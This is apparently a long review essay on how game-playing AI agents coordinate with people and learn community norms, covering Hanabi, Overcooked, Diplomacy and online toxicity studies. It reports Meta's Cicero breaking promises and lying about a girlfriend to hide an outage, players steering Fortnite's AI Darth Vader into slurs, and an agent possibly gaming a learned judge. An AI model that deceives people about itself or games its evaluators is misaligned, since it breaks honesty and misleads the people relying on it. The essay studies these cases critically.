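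Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), collected published scores for agents of this kind. The studies behind these scores used different conditions, so only the large gaps mean much:

| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | no result |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
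| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The three agents play equally well with copies of themselves. The extra task of predicting whether each card is playable made separately trained agents compatible with one another, but an agent trained this way still scored only 9.2 with people. Other-Play, whose training discourages arbitrary codes such as giving red a special meaning, scored much higher with people.

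### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested their explanation in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup in a dish for 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks keep colliding, one shaped like a ring, and one where neither cook can make a soup alone.

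They recorded 12 to 17 games by pairs of people in each kitchen and split these at random into two halves. They trained a behaviour-cloning model of a human cook on one half, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as well as possible with that model as its partner. They trained a second model on the other half to stand in for an unfamiliar person in tests. The agent therefore learned about people from only six to eight games per kitchen.

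Agents trained by self-play scored far lower with the stand-in than with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match even a plain behaviour clone. The agent trained with the human model did better than both.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for best in the other two. Over all five, it did better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and agents trained in a small population (p < 0.01). The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In the cramped kitchen, they learned which way the self-play agent always carried its soup and kept out of its way.

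The researchers discarded 41 games, many of them because people were testing the agent's reactions instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). I think the exclusion is reasonable for a study of cooperation, but people in public matches will also test a bot.

The agents' behaviour in the ring fits the explanation. Self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept bumping into people who came the other way until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's direction when carrying onions.

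The agent might have benefited from having a less predictable partner, whether or not that partner was humanlike. Carroll and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population had the same problems as the self-play agents. But each population contained only three agents, so it offered little variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) offers some evidence for the variety explanation. It describes CoMeDi, an agent prepared to play with many different conventions found during training. In a study with 25 people, participants averaged 3.25 in the ring kitchen with a human expert, and CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat that score (p = 0.045). The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned only the most common one would have clashed with some participants.

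### Scoring well without abandoning human habits

Training with a human model has a weakness of its own. A clone behaves oddly in situations that its recordings don't cover, and an agent that maximizes its score with the clone may learn to exploit that oddness. Human-regularized learning deals with this by penalizing the agent for departing from human play. If τ(a) is the probability that a model of human play gives to action a, and u(a) is the score the agent expects from that action, the agent chooses its own probabilities π to maximize

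Σ π(a) · u(a) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where D is the KL divergence, here a measure of how far the agent's choices depart from the human model's, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. This means that u(a) − λ · ln[π(a) / τ(a)] has the same value for every action. Solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

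Suppose people run from the corner 80 per cent of the time and stay with the healer the other 20 per cent, and staying is worth one unit more, so τ = (0.8, 0.2) and u = (0, 1). At λ = 5, the weights are 0.8 for running and 0.2 · exp(0.2) ≈ 0.24 for staying, so the agent stays 0.24 / 1.04 ≈ 23 per cent of the time. It stays 40 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 97 per cent at λ = 0.2.

Human-regularized learning makes an unusual choice more common if it is valuable enough, whereas a lower sampling temperature makes unusual choices rarer however useful they are.

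If two actions are worth the same, exp(u/λ) is the same for both, so the agent copies the human probabilities exactly, whatever λ is. This is why the method suits conventions. Going left and going right may be equally good in themselves, and the agent learns from the human model which one people use.

The method can also keep an agent on a convention that is slightly worse than another. Suppose two teammates get 1 point if both go left, 1.2 if both go right and nothing if they go different ways, and that people go left nine times in ten. Copies of an agent trained by self-play could easily settle on going right, because that scores more. But an agent paired with a person can expect 0.9 points from going left and 0.12 from going right. At λ = 0.2, a human-regularized agent goes left more than 99 per cent of the time, which is the better choice unless it can persuade everybody else to switch.

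If the human model gives an action zero probability (τ(a) = 0), the agent never takes it, even if doing so would win the match. Networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but at a high λ the agent will still miss good moves that people haven't discovered.

### A population of mixed skill

With a single λ, every player is modelled as equally attached to habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) instead draws a λ for each player from a distribution. A player with a high λ does what people usually do, and one with a low λ nearly always finds the best move.

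The difference matters most when a mistake has serious consequences. In the corner example, if half the players have λ = 5 and half have λ = 0.2, they stay 60 per cent of the time on average, and a single λ of about 0.55 would give the same figure. If staying were worth five units more than running instead of one, the single λ would predict that almost nobody runs, while the mixture would predict that 30 per cent still do, because players with λ = 5 would still run about 60 per cent of the time. In a public match, an agent that used the single λ would wrongly count on its teammates to get every important decision right.

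The agent doesn't have to play like the average of this mixture. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent predicts the other players using the whole range of λ but chooses its own moves with a very low λ, so it can play strongly while allowing for weaker players.

The mixture doesn't cover every level of skill, though. As λ grows, the policy approaches the human model τ, so varying λ only produces players who are at least as good as that model. To produce beginners who are worse, the developer would need a human model that takes ratings into account, as Maia-2 does in chess.

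### The Diplomacy tournament

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time, and a player can order a unit to support someone else's attack or defence. Bakhtin and colleagues used the version without negotiation, in which players can signal an alliance only through their moves. Their agent, Diplodocus, uses a network trained by behaviour cloning on recorded human games as τ, and this network stays fixed while the agent improves by playing against itself. On each turn, Diplodocus considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of each player's sets in response to the other players' probabilities.

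The researchers organized a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. Four agents played 50 games each. A player's share of a game's points depends on the square of the number of centres they hold, and an equal share is about 14 per cent.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank by Elo, of 43 |
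|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human penalty, higher λ values | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of λ values | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a clone of human players | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

(The ranking by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of the other players, covers everyone with at least five games.)

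DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with. Playing with six people, DORA scored slightly less than an equal share, about half of what Diplodocus-High scored. The gap of 14 points is nearly three times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that self-play alone was the wrong way to prepare for this game.

The evidence for the penalty itself is weaker. BRBot also learned from human games but had no penalty on its own play, and its tournament score was within the margin of error of both Diplodocus agents' scores. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the tournament also doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. In a separate test among AI agents, many of them built to resemble people, however, the Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 per cent, compared with 18 for BRBot.

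Starting from human play wasn't enough on its own. An agent that did so and then trained without a penalty drifted away from human moves and scored 15 per cent in the test among AI agents.

### Whose games trained the human model

The choice of population matters most when the penalty is large or the options are close in value. If the people in the corner example had stayed 80 per cent of the time instead of 20, the agent's rate of staying would rise from 23 to 83 per cent at λ = 5, but only from 97 to 99.8 per cent at λ = 0.2. If both actions were worth the same, the population's behaviour alone would determine how often the agent chose each one.

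Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, show how this works with real people. They trained a human model for Hanabi on about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena. The data included every game from a certain period, with an average score of 15.9. They then simulated players of different strengths using a mixture of λ values, and trained an agent to partner them while keeping a penalty on the agent's own play.

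Fifty-six volunteers each played with this agent, with a simpler agent trained to play with a clone, and with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Nobody could chat, and all names were random. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Volunteers, by self-rated skill | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With the human-regularized agent |
|---|---|---|---|
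| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Everyone, with 2 newcomers | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Human experts were excellent partners for each other but poor ones for beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which its members recognize at once. A beginner doesn't know these conventions, so she won't understand an expert's hint that relies on them. The agents learned from a website where few of those experts play. Both agents were better partners than the human experts for beginners and intermediate players, but worse for experts.

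Most of these figures have standard errors of two or three points, because each person played only one game with each partner. The human-regularized agent's overall lead over human experts is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The difference between the two agents could also be due to chance. In a second experiment, experts played over 100 games with each agent and averaged 22.2 points with the human-regularized agent and 21.2 with the other (p = 0.097).

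If the researchers had trained τ on games from the experts' forums, I would expect the agent to do better with experts and worse with beginners. The right population to train on is the people the agent will play with, and an average of all players is a compromise for when the developer can't know who they will be.

Game records can also misrepresent the population they come from. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that players in online game rooms often quit once a perfect score is out of reach. If a site records only finished games, a model trained on those records will learn from too few games that went wrong, which is when a partner most needs to know what people do.

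### A good score and a liked partner

In their own experiment, Siu and colleagues compared Other-Play, a learned agent, with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules and uses common human conventions. Twenty-nine people played three games with each, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular.

Scores with SmartBot and the learned agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust, teamwork and how well they understood it. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found the learned agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team did well.

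With 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in score, but its result fits a larger experiment. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports on 241 people who played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a pool of eight. Once the researchers left out an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the team's score and people's rating of the teamwork was only 0.20, so the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. The participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about the score.

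All three agents trained with off-belief learning were among the most popular, though they had not learned from people. This method starts with an agent that takes a hint only as information about the cards and ignores why its partner gave it. Each later agent assumes that its partner plays like the previous one. I suspect people could work out what these agents meant because their hints start from the literal meaning that everyone learns with the rules. An agent can therefore be a good partner without copying a particular group's conventions, if its own are easy to understand.

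People were also quick to notice moves that looked senseless. Participants could press a button when they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent should have known the card was unplayable.

SmartBot's advantage did not clearly reappear in the 2025 experiment, where its ratings were comparable to Other-Play's, although Siu and colleagues describe this as agreeing with their earlier study. The researchers also tested no agents that imitate people, because the developers of the ones they had in mind, including Hu and colleagues, had not released their models. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether people would like a human-regularized agent more than one trained by off-belief learning.

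The Diplomacy experts had mixed feelings too. After reviewing tournament games without knowing which agent was which, all three said they would most like to cooperate with one of the Diplodocus agents. But one picked Diplodocus-Low and said that Diplodocus-High, the tournament's winner, was the agent he would least like to work with, because it seemed to play only for itself.

### Joining people it has never met

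An agent can also learn its partner's habits during the game. *CooT* (2025) describes an *Overcooked* agent that tries to do this from the play it has just seen, without retraining. In its human study, participants played one game with each of seven agents in three kitchens. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses a Hanabi study to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Each of its 94 participants played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

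The 2026 paper acknowledges that these partnerships are much shorter than those in a squad that plays together every week. One or two games test how well an agent guesses a stranger's conventions, but not whether the agent and its partner can develop their own.

An agent works best with people when it both knows the population's conventions and adapts to each individual. Suppose 80 per cent of people always go left and 20 per cent always go right. An agent that always goes left matches its partner 80 per cent of the time. An agent that goes left first, and then copies whatever its partner did last, is wrong only in its first meeting with each person who goes right. Over ten meetings with each person, it matches 98 per cent of the time.

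Matching a partner's convention works only if the partner keeps to it. If an agent and a person who usually goes right start on different sides and each copies the other's last move, they both switch every time and never choose the same side. One of them has to stick to a choice while the other adapts, as people do when they step aside for each other in a corridor. An agent that can only adapt may therefore be no better a partner than one that always sticks to its choice.

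### Where the argument stops

The argument for matching human conventions is that they help the team score. It doesn't justify copying habits that teammates don't rely on, such as bumping into walls or forgetting to reload. It would also stop applying if people could learn the agent's convention in a few minutes and the team then did better. It applies to opponents only to the extent that predicting them helps the agent win.

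The shared score also may not reflect what the partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. If a player dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with a variety of partners may add onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless and hurts the score. But suppose the agent instead cleared the pot and cooked an onion soup for the same number of points. By the shared score it would be just as good a partner, even though the player wanted to make tomato soup.

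A human-regularized agent also picks up any human behaviour in the recordings that raises its reward or lowers it only slightly. In Diplomacy with negotiation, that includes lying. In a team game, it may include leaving a weak player behind because the others score more without her, even if most of them would say a good teammate shouldn't do that.

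## Should the agent do what players do or what they approve of?

Recordings of human matches include insults, sabotage, quitting and the use of bugs to gain an unfair advantage. An agent that matches the recordings perfectly will do these things as often as people do. Eliminating this behaviour makes the agent play differently from the people it learned from, and some measures of human-likeness penalise that heavily.

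Suppose that players insult a teammate 10 per cent of the time after losing a fight, and that an agent never does so but otherwise behaves exactly like them. The KL divergence D(P ‖ Q) between players and agent is infinite, because the agent has zero probability of doing something that players sometimes do. With the distributions swapped, the divergence is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, and the total variation distance is 0.10. A researcher can avoid the problem by removing the insults from the human record before comparing, but somebody then has to decide which acts to remove.

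### How a common act can be unpopular

Suppose one player in ten insults somebody in every match, while the other nine never do and wish nobody did. A match of eight strangers then has a 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 per cent chance of including an insulter, so most matches contain insults even though 90 per cent of players disapprove of them. The Anti-Defamation League's *Caught in a Vicious Cycle* reports that 86 per cent of adults aged 18 to 45 in a 2022 survey had experienced harassment in online multiplayer games. That figure counts people who were harassed, so it is compatible with a small minority doing most of the harassing.

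People also do things they object to in others. If every player in an eight-player game quits one match in twenty, and hates it when anyone else quits, somebody will quit in 34 per cent of matches.

An agent cloned from these players would insult somebody in one match in ten and quit one match in twenty. Lowering the sampling temperature would suppress these habits, but it would also suppress every other unusual choice, including useful ones such as staying with the healer, and it would increase any bad habit that most players share. The developer needs evidence of what players approve of (their injunctive norms) to tell bad habits from good ones.

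### Asking players to judge

The direct method is to show people an act and ask what they think of it. In *Don't You Know That You're Toxic*, Beres, Frommel and colleagues (2021) played three recordings of voice chat from the team shooter *Overwatch* to 106 people who play online games. They rated each recording from 1 to 7 for toxicity (players' word for abusive or disruptive conduct) and said whether they would report it.

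| Recording | Average rating | Would report | Unsure | Would not report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly talk about tactics | 2.7 | 1 | 0 | 105 |
| Criticism that turns into insults about skill | 3.6 | 9 | 7 | 90 |
| Slurs, sexual taunts and abuse of a woman | 4.8 | 45 | 5 | 56 |

More than half of the participants would not have reported the worst recording, but this doesn't mean they approved of it. Some called it acceptable or thought it was banter. Others said games are like that, which is a claim about what people commonly do, or that it was none of their business, which implies no opinion about the abuse.

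A better survey would ask each player whether she thinks the act is wrong and, separately, whether she believes most other players think so. The second belief is the normative expectation in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. Only the two answers together can reveal pluralistic ignorance about slurs.

The answers also varied between participants. Those who scored higher on a scale of dehumanising attitudes towards opponents found the worst recording less toxic. Those who knew *Overwatch* well found it slightly more toxic, which counts against the idea that only people unfamiliar with the game mind. But 46 of the 106 participants had never earned a competitive rank in the game, so the results may not reflect the views of its regular players.

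Studio staff may object to different conduct than players do. Kowert and Kilmer (2024), in *Perceptions of Harm in Online Gaming*, compared 100 players, most of them in the UK, with 34 professionals who work on player safety. The two groups largely agreed about which kinds of conduct are most harmful. They differed most clearly on cheating, repetitive use of the same move, inappropriate role-playing and "contrary play", which means playing in a way that most players don't intend. The professionals generally rated these as more harmful than the players did. An agent that discovered an odd but legal strategy might therefore bother the studio more than the players. Because the study compared group averages, it doesn't show how much people within each group disagree.

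### How far judges agree

In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), three game researchers independently labelled 100 messages from gaming channels on the streaming site Twitch. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.55. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two judges who each call half the messages toxic would agree on half of them by chance, so a kappa of 0.55 means they agree on about 78 per cent. The average kappa for the type of toxicity was only 0.32.

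Written rules can greatly raise agreement between annotators. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) studied communities around otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. In a pilot, two annotators who had each played such games for over six years worked with explicit rules for borderline cases, and their agreement about whom a message targeted rose from 0.40 to 0.84. Their final agreement shows that two people can apply the rules consistently, but other fans might have written different rules.

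Some disagreement between annotators comes from context. In a dataset of game chat called GameTox, *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) found 340 distinct messages that annotators had labelled differently in different sessions, mostly as harmless in one and as an insult in another. The paper treats these conflicts as noise and uses majority labels to correct some of them. But both labels may be right, since "nice shot" is praise after a hit and mockery after a miss. An agent that learned only the majority label would use the phrase as praise even after a miss.

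### Reports from angry players

A large game produces millions of reports from people who were in the match. Players interviewed for *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (Yin, Shen and Xiao, 2026) said they report both to protect others and to get revenge. In a survey of 98 players, preventing future toxic behaviour scored 4.62 out of 5 as a motive, while personal satisfaction or closure scored 3.10. However, people may prefer to describe themselves as public-spirited, and one interviewee admitted reporting people for fun after losing.

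*Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) analysed 10.9 million reports from *League of Legends*, a game in which teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Reports came disproportionately from matches that the accused player's team had lost. Players accused of dying on purpose or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15 per cent of the reported matches. Sabotage causes defeats, so the low win rate alone doesn't show that the accusers were unfair.

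Kwak and colleagues found that independent reviewers pardoned fewer of the players accused after a defeat. They had expected the reviewers to pardon more of them if losing teams were looking for someone to blame. The result is some evidence that the reports were fair, but the reviewers could see which team had won, so they may have shared the accusers' bias.

Whether people report a player also depends on whether that player is a teammate or an opponent. An offensive player name affects both teams equally, yet only opponents reported a name in 23,966 matches, and only teammates did in 16,339. Part of the gap arises because each player has five opponents and only four teammates, but after adjusting for that, opponents were still about 17 per cent more likely to report.

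Most witnesses report nothing. Even matches with at least one report averaged only 1.8 reports, although four or nine other players had usually seen what happened. The odds of an opponent reporting sabotage were about 16 times higher when somebody used the word "report" in the chat that both teams can read. The request may have persuaded opponents, or players may ask for reports mainly in the worst cases. Either way, a low number of reports is poor evidence that players approve.

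Reports would be an especially bad way to judge an AI player. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) point out in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* that players knew *League of Legends* did not punish lack of skill. Somebody angry at a weak teammate might therefore report him for dying on purpose. A weak bot would attract the same accusation, so a studio that counted reports against its agent would partly be measuring how well the agent plays.

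### Verdicts

The studio behind *League of Legends*, Riot Games, sent players with hundreds of reports to the Tribunal, where experienced players read the chat logs and match statistics and voted to punish or pardon. A case drew roughly 100 to 150 votes. Kwak and colleagues collected the results from three regions in April 2013:

| | North America | Western Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
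| Accused players pardoned | 19% | 14% | 15% |
| Reports of abusive language that ended in a pardon | 14% | 10% | 17% |
| Reports of sabotage that ended in punishment by an "overwhelming majority" | 27% | 24% | 48% |

Reviewers rejected about one case in six, even though every accused player had been reported hundreds of times. Korean reviewers were the most lenient about abuse and the most united against sabotage. The researchers attribute this to a culture that puts the group's success first. That is plausible, but the Korean Tribunal also opened 18 months after the other two and judged different players.

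A majority verdict doesn't show how divided the voters were. If each of 101 reviewers independently has a 55 per cent chance of voting to punish, the majority will punish about 84 per cent of the time. An agent trained on the verdicts would learn that the community condemns the act, even though almost half of it doesn't. The share of votes would be more useful, but Riot published only three levels of agreement, and Blackburn and Kwak could not find out what vote shares separated them.

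The Tribunal also gave reviewers an accuracy score and showed them the final decision afterwards. This encouraged careful voting, but it also gave reviewers who wanted a high score a reason to vote as they expected others to. The verdicts may therefore reflect what reviewers believed the community condemned, which can differ from what they condemned themselves.

Riot's choices also affected the evidence. Players could report someone for leaving a match, but the Tribunal did not hear those cases, so its verdicts don't cover quitting. A studio has even more influence when its paid moderators decide cases, because they apply rules it wrote. Their decisions are better evidence of what the studio will tolerate than of what players want from one another.

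Developers can use verdicts to train a program to judge new behaviour, but an agent may exploit that program. Blackburn and Kwak built one that could tell a punished case from a pardoned one about 80 per cent of the time. The number of messages the accused had sent was among its best predictors. An agent trained to satisfy such a program might stop sending messages, even though refusing to communicate with the team was itself an offence players could report.

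### Working out the rules from who gets punished

An agent can also infer norms from the reactions it sees. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let simulated agents see every punishment in their group. Each agent learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish as the group did. Shared norms emerged, and the study examined when they helped the group. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that infer explicit rules from how everyone behaves. It distinguishes a sanction's role as evidence that a norm exists from its role as a reason to comply.

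Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its community has a rule against abandoning the healer and that it has none. If there is a rule, 30 per cent of players who run get a rebuke. If there is none, 10 per cent still do, because people are rude. The agent sees ten players run, three of whom get a rebuke. The evidence favours a rule by a factor of

(0.3 / 0.1)³ × (0.7 / 0.9)⁷ ≈ 4.6

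so the probability that the rule exists rises from 50 to 82 per cent. But if all ten retreats happened in losing matches, where people rebuke 30 per cent of their teammates for anything, the same observations are no evidence at all.

Harassment can look like players enforcing a rule. In the worst *Overwatch* recording, a player dismissed what a teammate said because she was a woman. An agent that treated every rebuke as punishment for breaking a rule could infer that women aren't allowed to speak. To avoid this, it would have to check whether players react the same way to the same behaviour regardless of who does it.

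The developer can use any measure of disapproval in the human-regularized formula from the cooperation studies. The agent chooses an act with a probability proportional to τ · exp(u / λ), where τ is how often people do it and u can include a penalty for disapproval. With λ = 1, a penalty of 2.4 cuts an act that people do 10 per cent of the time to about 1 per cent, but cuts one that they do 60 per cent of the time only to 12 per cent. The developer therefore has to give approval more weight to suppress a bad habit that is more widespread.

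### Lying in Diplomacy

Whether an act is wrong can depend on the game. Diplomacy's players negotiate in private and may say anything they like, so a lie that would end a friendship outside the game is an ordinary move. Diplodocus played the version without talking. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game, negotiating in English.

Cicero's language model writes messages to fit the moves the system has planned. This should make a promise accurate when Cicero sends it, but it doesn't stop Cicero from breaking the promise if another move later looks better. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, examined Cicero's games and found broken agreements and outright lies, including a commitment that, in the survey's account, Cicero never intended to keep. Once, when technical trouble took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence to a human player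 with a story about a girlfriend.

Selected examples can't show whether Cicero lied more than people do. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero. A program compared the moves players promised in their messages with the moves they made, and the human players marked each message they received as true or false.

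| Messages | Program detected a broken promise | Recipient suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| People to people | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| People to Cicero | 1.2% | not measured |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although by the program's count it broke promises half as often as they did. The participants knew that bots were playing and became good at recognising them, which may have made them suspicious. They were also poor at detecting lies, identifying only 5 of the 45 messages that other people had marked as lies when sending them.

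The figures for broken promises are rough. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it missed nearly 30 per cent of the real ones. It could also check only promises about particular moves, so a player who agreed to a lasting alliance and then attacked would not be counted as breaking a promise unless the attack contradicted a specific move they had promised. Cicero may therefore have been less deceptive than its opponents, or deceptive in ways the program couldn't detect.

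People lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7 per cent for lies to Cicero and 0.6 per cent for lies to other people, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3 per cent for Cicero and 2.0 per cent for people, a smaller but still clear relative difference. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they expected it not to hold a grudge.

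If the aim were to match how often humans break promises, these results would suggest making Cicero less honest. Few people would call that better alignment, and the reason must come from something other than data on how people play.

### Do the rules of the game settle it?

On one view, a game's rules decide what is acceptable in it. Everyone who joins a game of Diplomacy knows that others may lie, and accepts this by playing. A false promise of support is like a bluff in poker, and the target is free to bluff back. Wongkamjan and colleagues hold that deception and betrayal are necessary for both mastering and enjoying the game. An agent that never lied would deprive players of part of what they came for. If they knew it was honest, it might also gain an unfair advantage, because it would be the only player whose promises everyone could trust.

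The opposing view is that an AI player owes people more than another human would. People accept the risk of betrayal partly since a traitor also takes a risk, because her victims remember her and may refuse to ally with her next time. An agent that plays under a new name in every game has no reputation to lose. One policy can also play thousands of games and learn which lies work best on beginners, which no human opponent has time to do.

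These arguments justify limits on an AI player, but not a ban on bluffing. A studio could give the agent a permanent name, so that players can hold its past behaviour against it, and could avoid training it to exploit particular kinds of people. The girlfriend story is different because it wasn't about the game. Agreeing to play Diplomacy means accepting lies about armies and alliances, but it is hard to argue that it also means accepting lies about whether an opponent has a private life. A human player might tell a similar lie to excuse an absence, but Cicero's also helped hide that it was a machine, and whether players are entitled to know that is a separate issue.

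Appealing to the rules works less well in most video games, because "the rules" could mean several things. The software permits whatever is physically possible, such as standing in a doorway so that a teammate can't get out. The studio's code of conduct forbids some of these actions, and players also disapprove of some that it doesn't forbid. Diplomacy is unusual in explicitly allowing players to lie, and players of a team shooter haven't consented to sabotage in a comparable way.

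### Communities and roles

A broader version of the first view applies beyond written rules. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats appropriate behaviour as specific to communities and roles, so no single standard covers every setting. A game developer should therefore ask what is appropriate for a healer in a ranked match, or for a villain in a children's adventure, and not expect the same answer for both.

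The approach explains why an insult can be friendly from a longtime teammate but hostile from a stranger. It also gives an AI player a reason to be more reserved than the people around it, since a newcomer to a squad can't mock people the way an old friend can. But the developer first has to identify the right community, which may not be the people in the match.

In May 2025, Epic Games added an AI version of Darth Vader to its shooter *Fortnite*. The character could join a player's team, and PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reports that it replied to voice and text chat from nearby players. Players soon got it to swear. Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite’s AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour* describes a streamer who put a swear word into a question about food. Vader repeated the question, including the swear word, and then scolded the streamer for vulgarity.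 Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that in another clip, Vader appeared to say an anti-gay slur.

Epic said it had changed the character within 30 minutes to stop the swearing, according to GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes a later fix for a reply to a prompt about carcinogens. The clips players shared show that they could steer the character, but not how often it misbehaved with people who weren't trying to make it do so.

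The players in those clips found a swearing Vader funny, so by their standards he was doing well. The studio had a wider audience in mind. In Disney's announcement, the family of the late James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films, said he had wanted fans of all ages to go on experiencing the character. Vader's role as a villain does not settle whether he should talk this way, since a villain can be threatening without using slurs. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected on other grounds, filing a legal complaint about the use of AI to portray the character.

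If an agent takes its norms from whoever is talking to it, those people can control how it behaves. It would be harder to steer if it learned norms from many matches in advance and used the current conversation only to choose among acts that the wider community accepts. It would then adapt less well to a group of friends with unusual but harmless habits, but that is a reasonable trade-off in a game full of strangers and children.

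### When the community's norms are bad

The strongest objection to following a community's norms is that the community may be wrong. Beres and colleagues argue that abuse in games sustains itself, because players who encounter it often come to see it as normal, and players who see it as normal are more likely to join in. If most players of a game thought it was fine to abuse women in voice chat, an agent that followed their norms would have no reason to object and might take part.

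Surveying only current players can also hide how much harm a norm does, because the people it hurts most may have left. Suppose a game has 1,000 players, of whom 700 don't mind slurs and 300 hate them. Each year, half of those who hate them quit. The share of players who don't mind rises from 70 per cent to 82 per cent after one year and 90 per cent after two, although nobody has changed their mind. A studio that surveyed its players every year would see growing acceptance of slurs and might relax its agent's rules. Including former players would give it a more accurate picture.

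Defenders of community norms can correctly reply that a game's players also belong to schools, workplaces and countries where most people condemn such abuse, and that the studio must obey laws and answer to parents. But in saying so they concede the main point, that the game's players don't have final authority over how the agent should treat them.

In practice, the studio should set some limits that no local norm can override, such as bans on slurs and on deliberately sabotaging teammates, and let the agent follow local custom within them. The studio can measure whom an act hurts and how many people object to it, but those measurements don't determine where the limits should be, so it has to decide that itself and defend its choice to people who disagree.

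## Do players want AI they cannot tell from people?

A studio can pass off an AI player as a person if it plays like one. Studios have a reason to do this, because a beginner may enjoy beating a bot more if she thinks it is human. The most detailed evidence comes from *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a shooter in which dozens of players land on one map and try to be the last alive. In 2020 its developer began adding AI opponents to some matches, and people who faced them went on to play more.

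### More play after the bots arrived

Yang, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, studied 3,798 PUBG players between December 2019 and August 2020. PUBG's developers had added bots to help beginners, who kept getting eliminated early and giving up. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* describes the bots as slightly worse than the average human. Players knew that some opponents were AI, but the game didn't label the bots during matches.

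The researchers compared how much play changed among people who met AI opponents with how much it changed over the same weeks among people who didn't. The first column of figures comes from George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it*, and the other two from the study's *Online Appendices for "Interlopers or Catalysts?"*

| | Reported increase | Increase in an alternative model | Increase per week in plain units |
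|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 16.7% | 78.1% | 0.25 games |
| Time played | 49.3% | not given | 2.5 minutes |
| Games with friends | 8.8% | 82.9% | 0.13 games |
| Time with friends | 27.7% | not given | 1.5 minutes |

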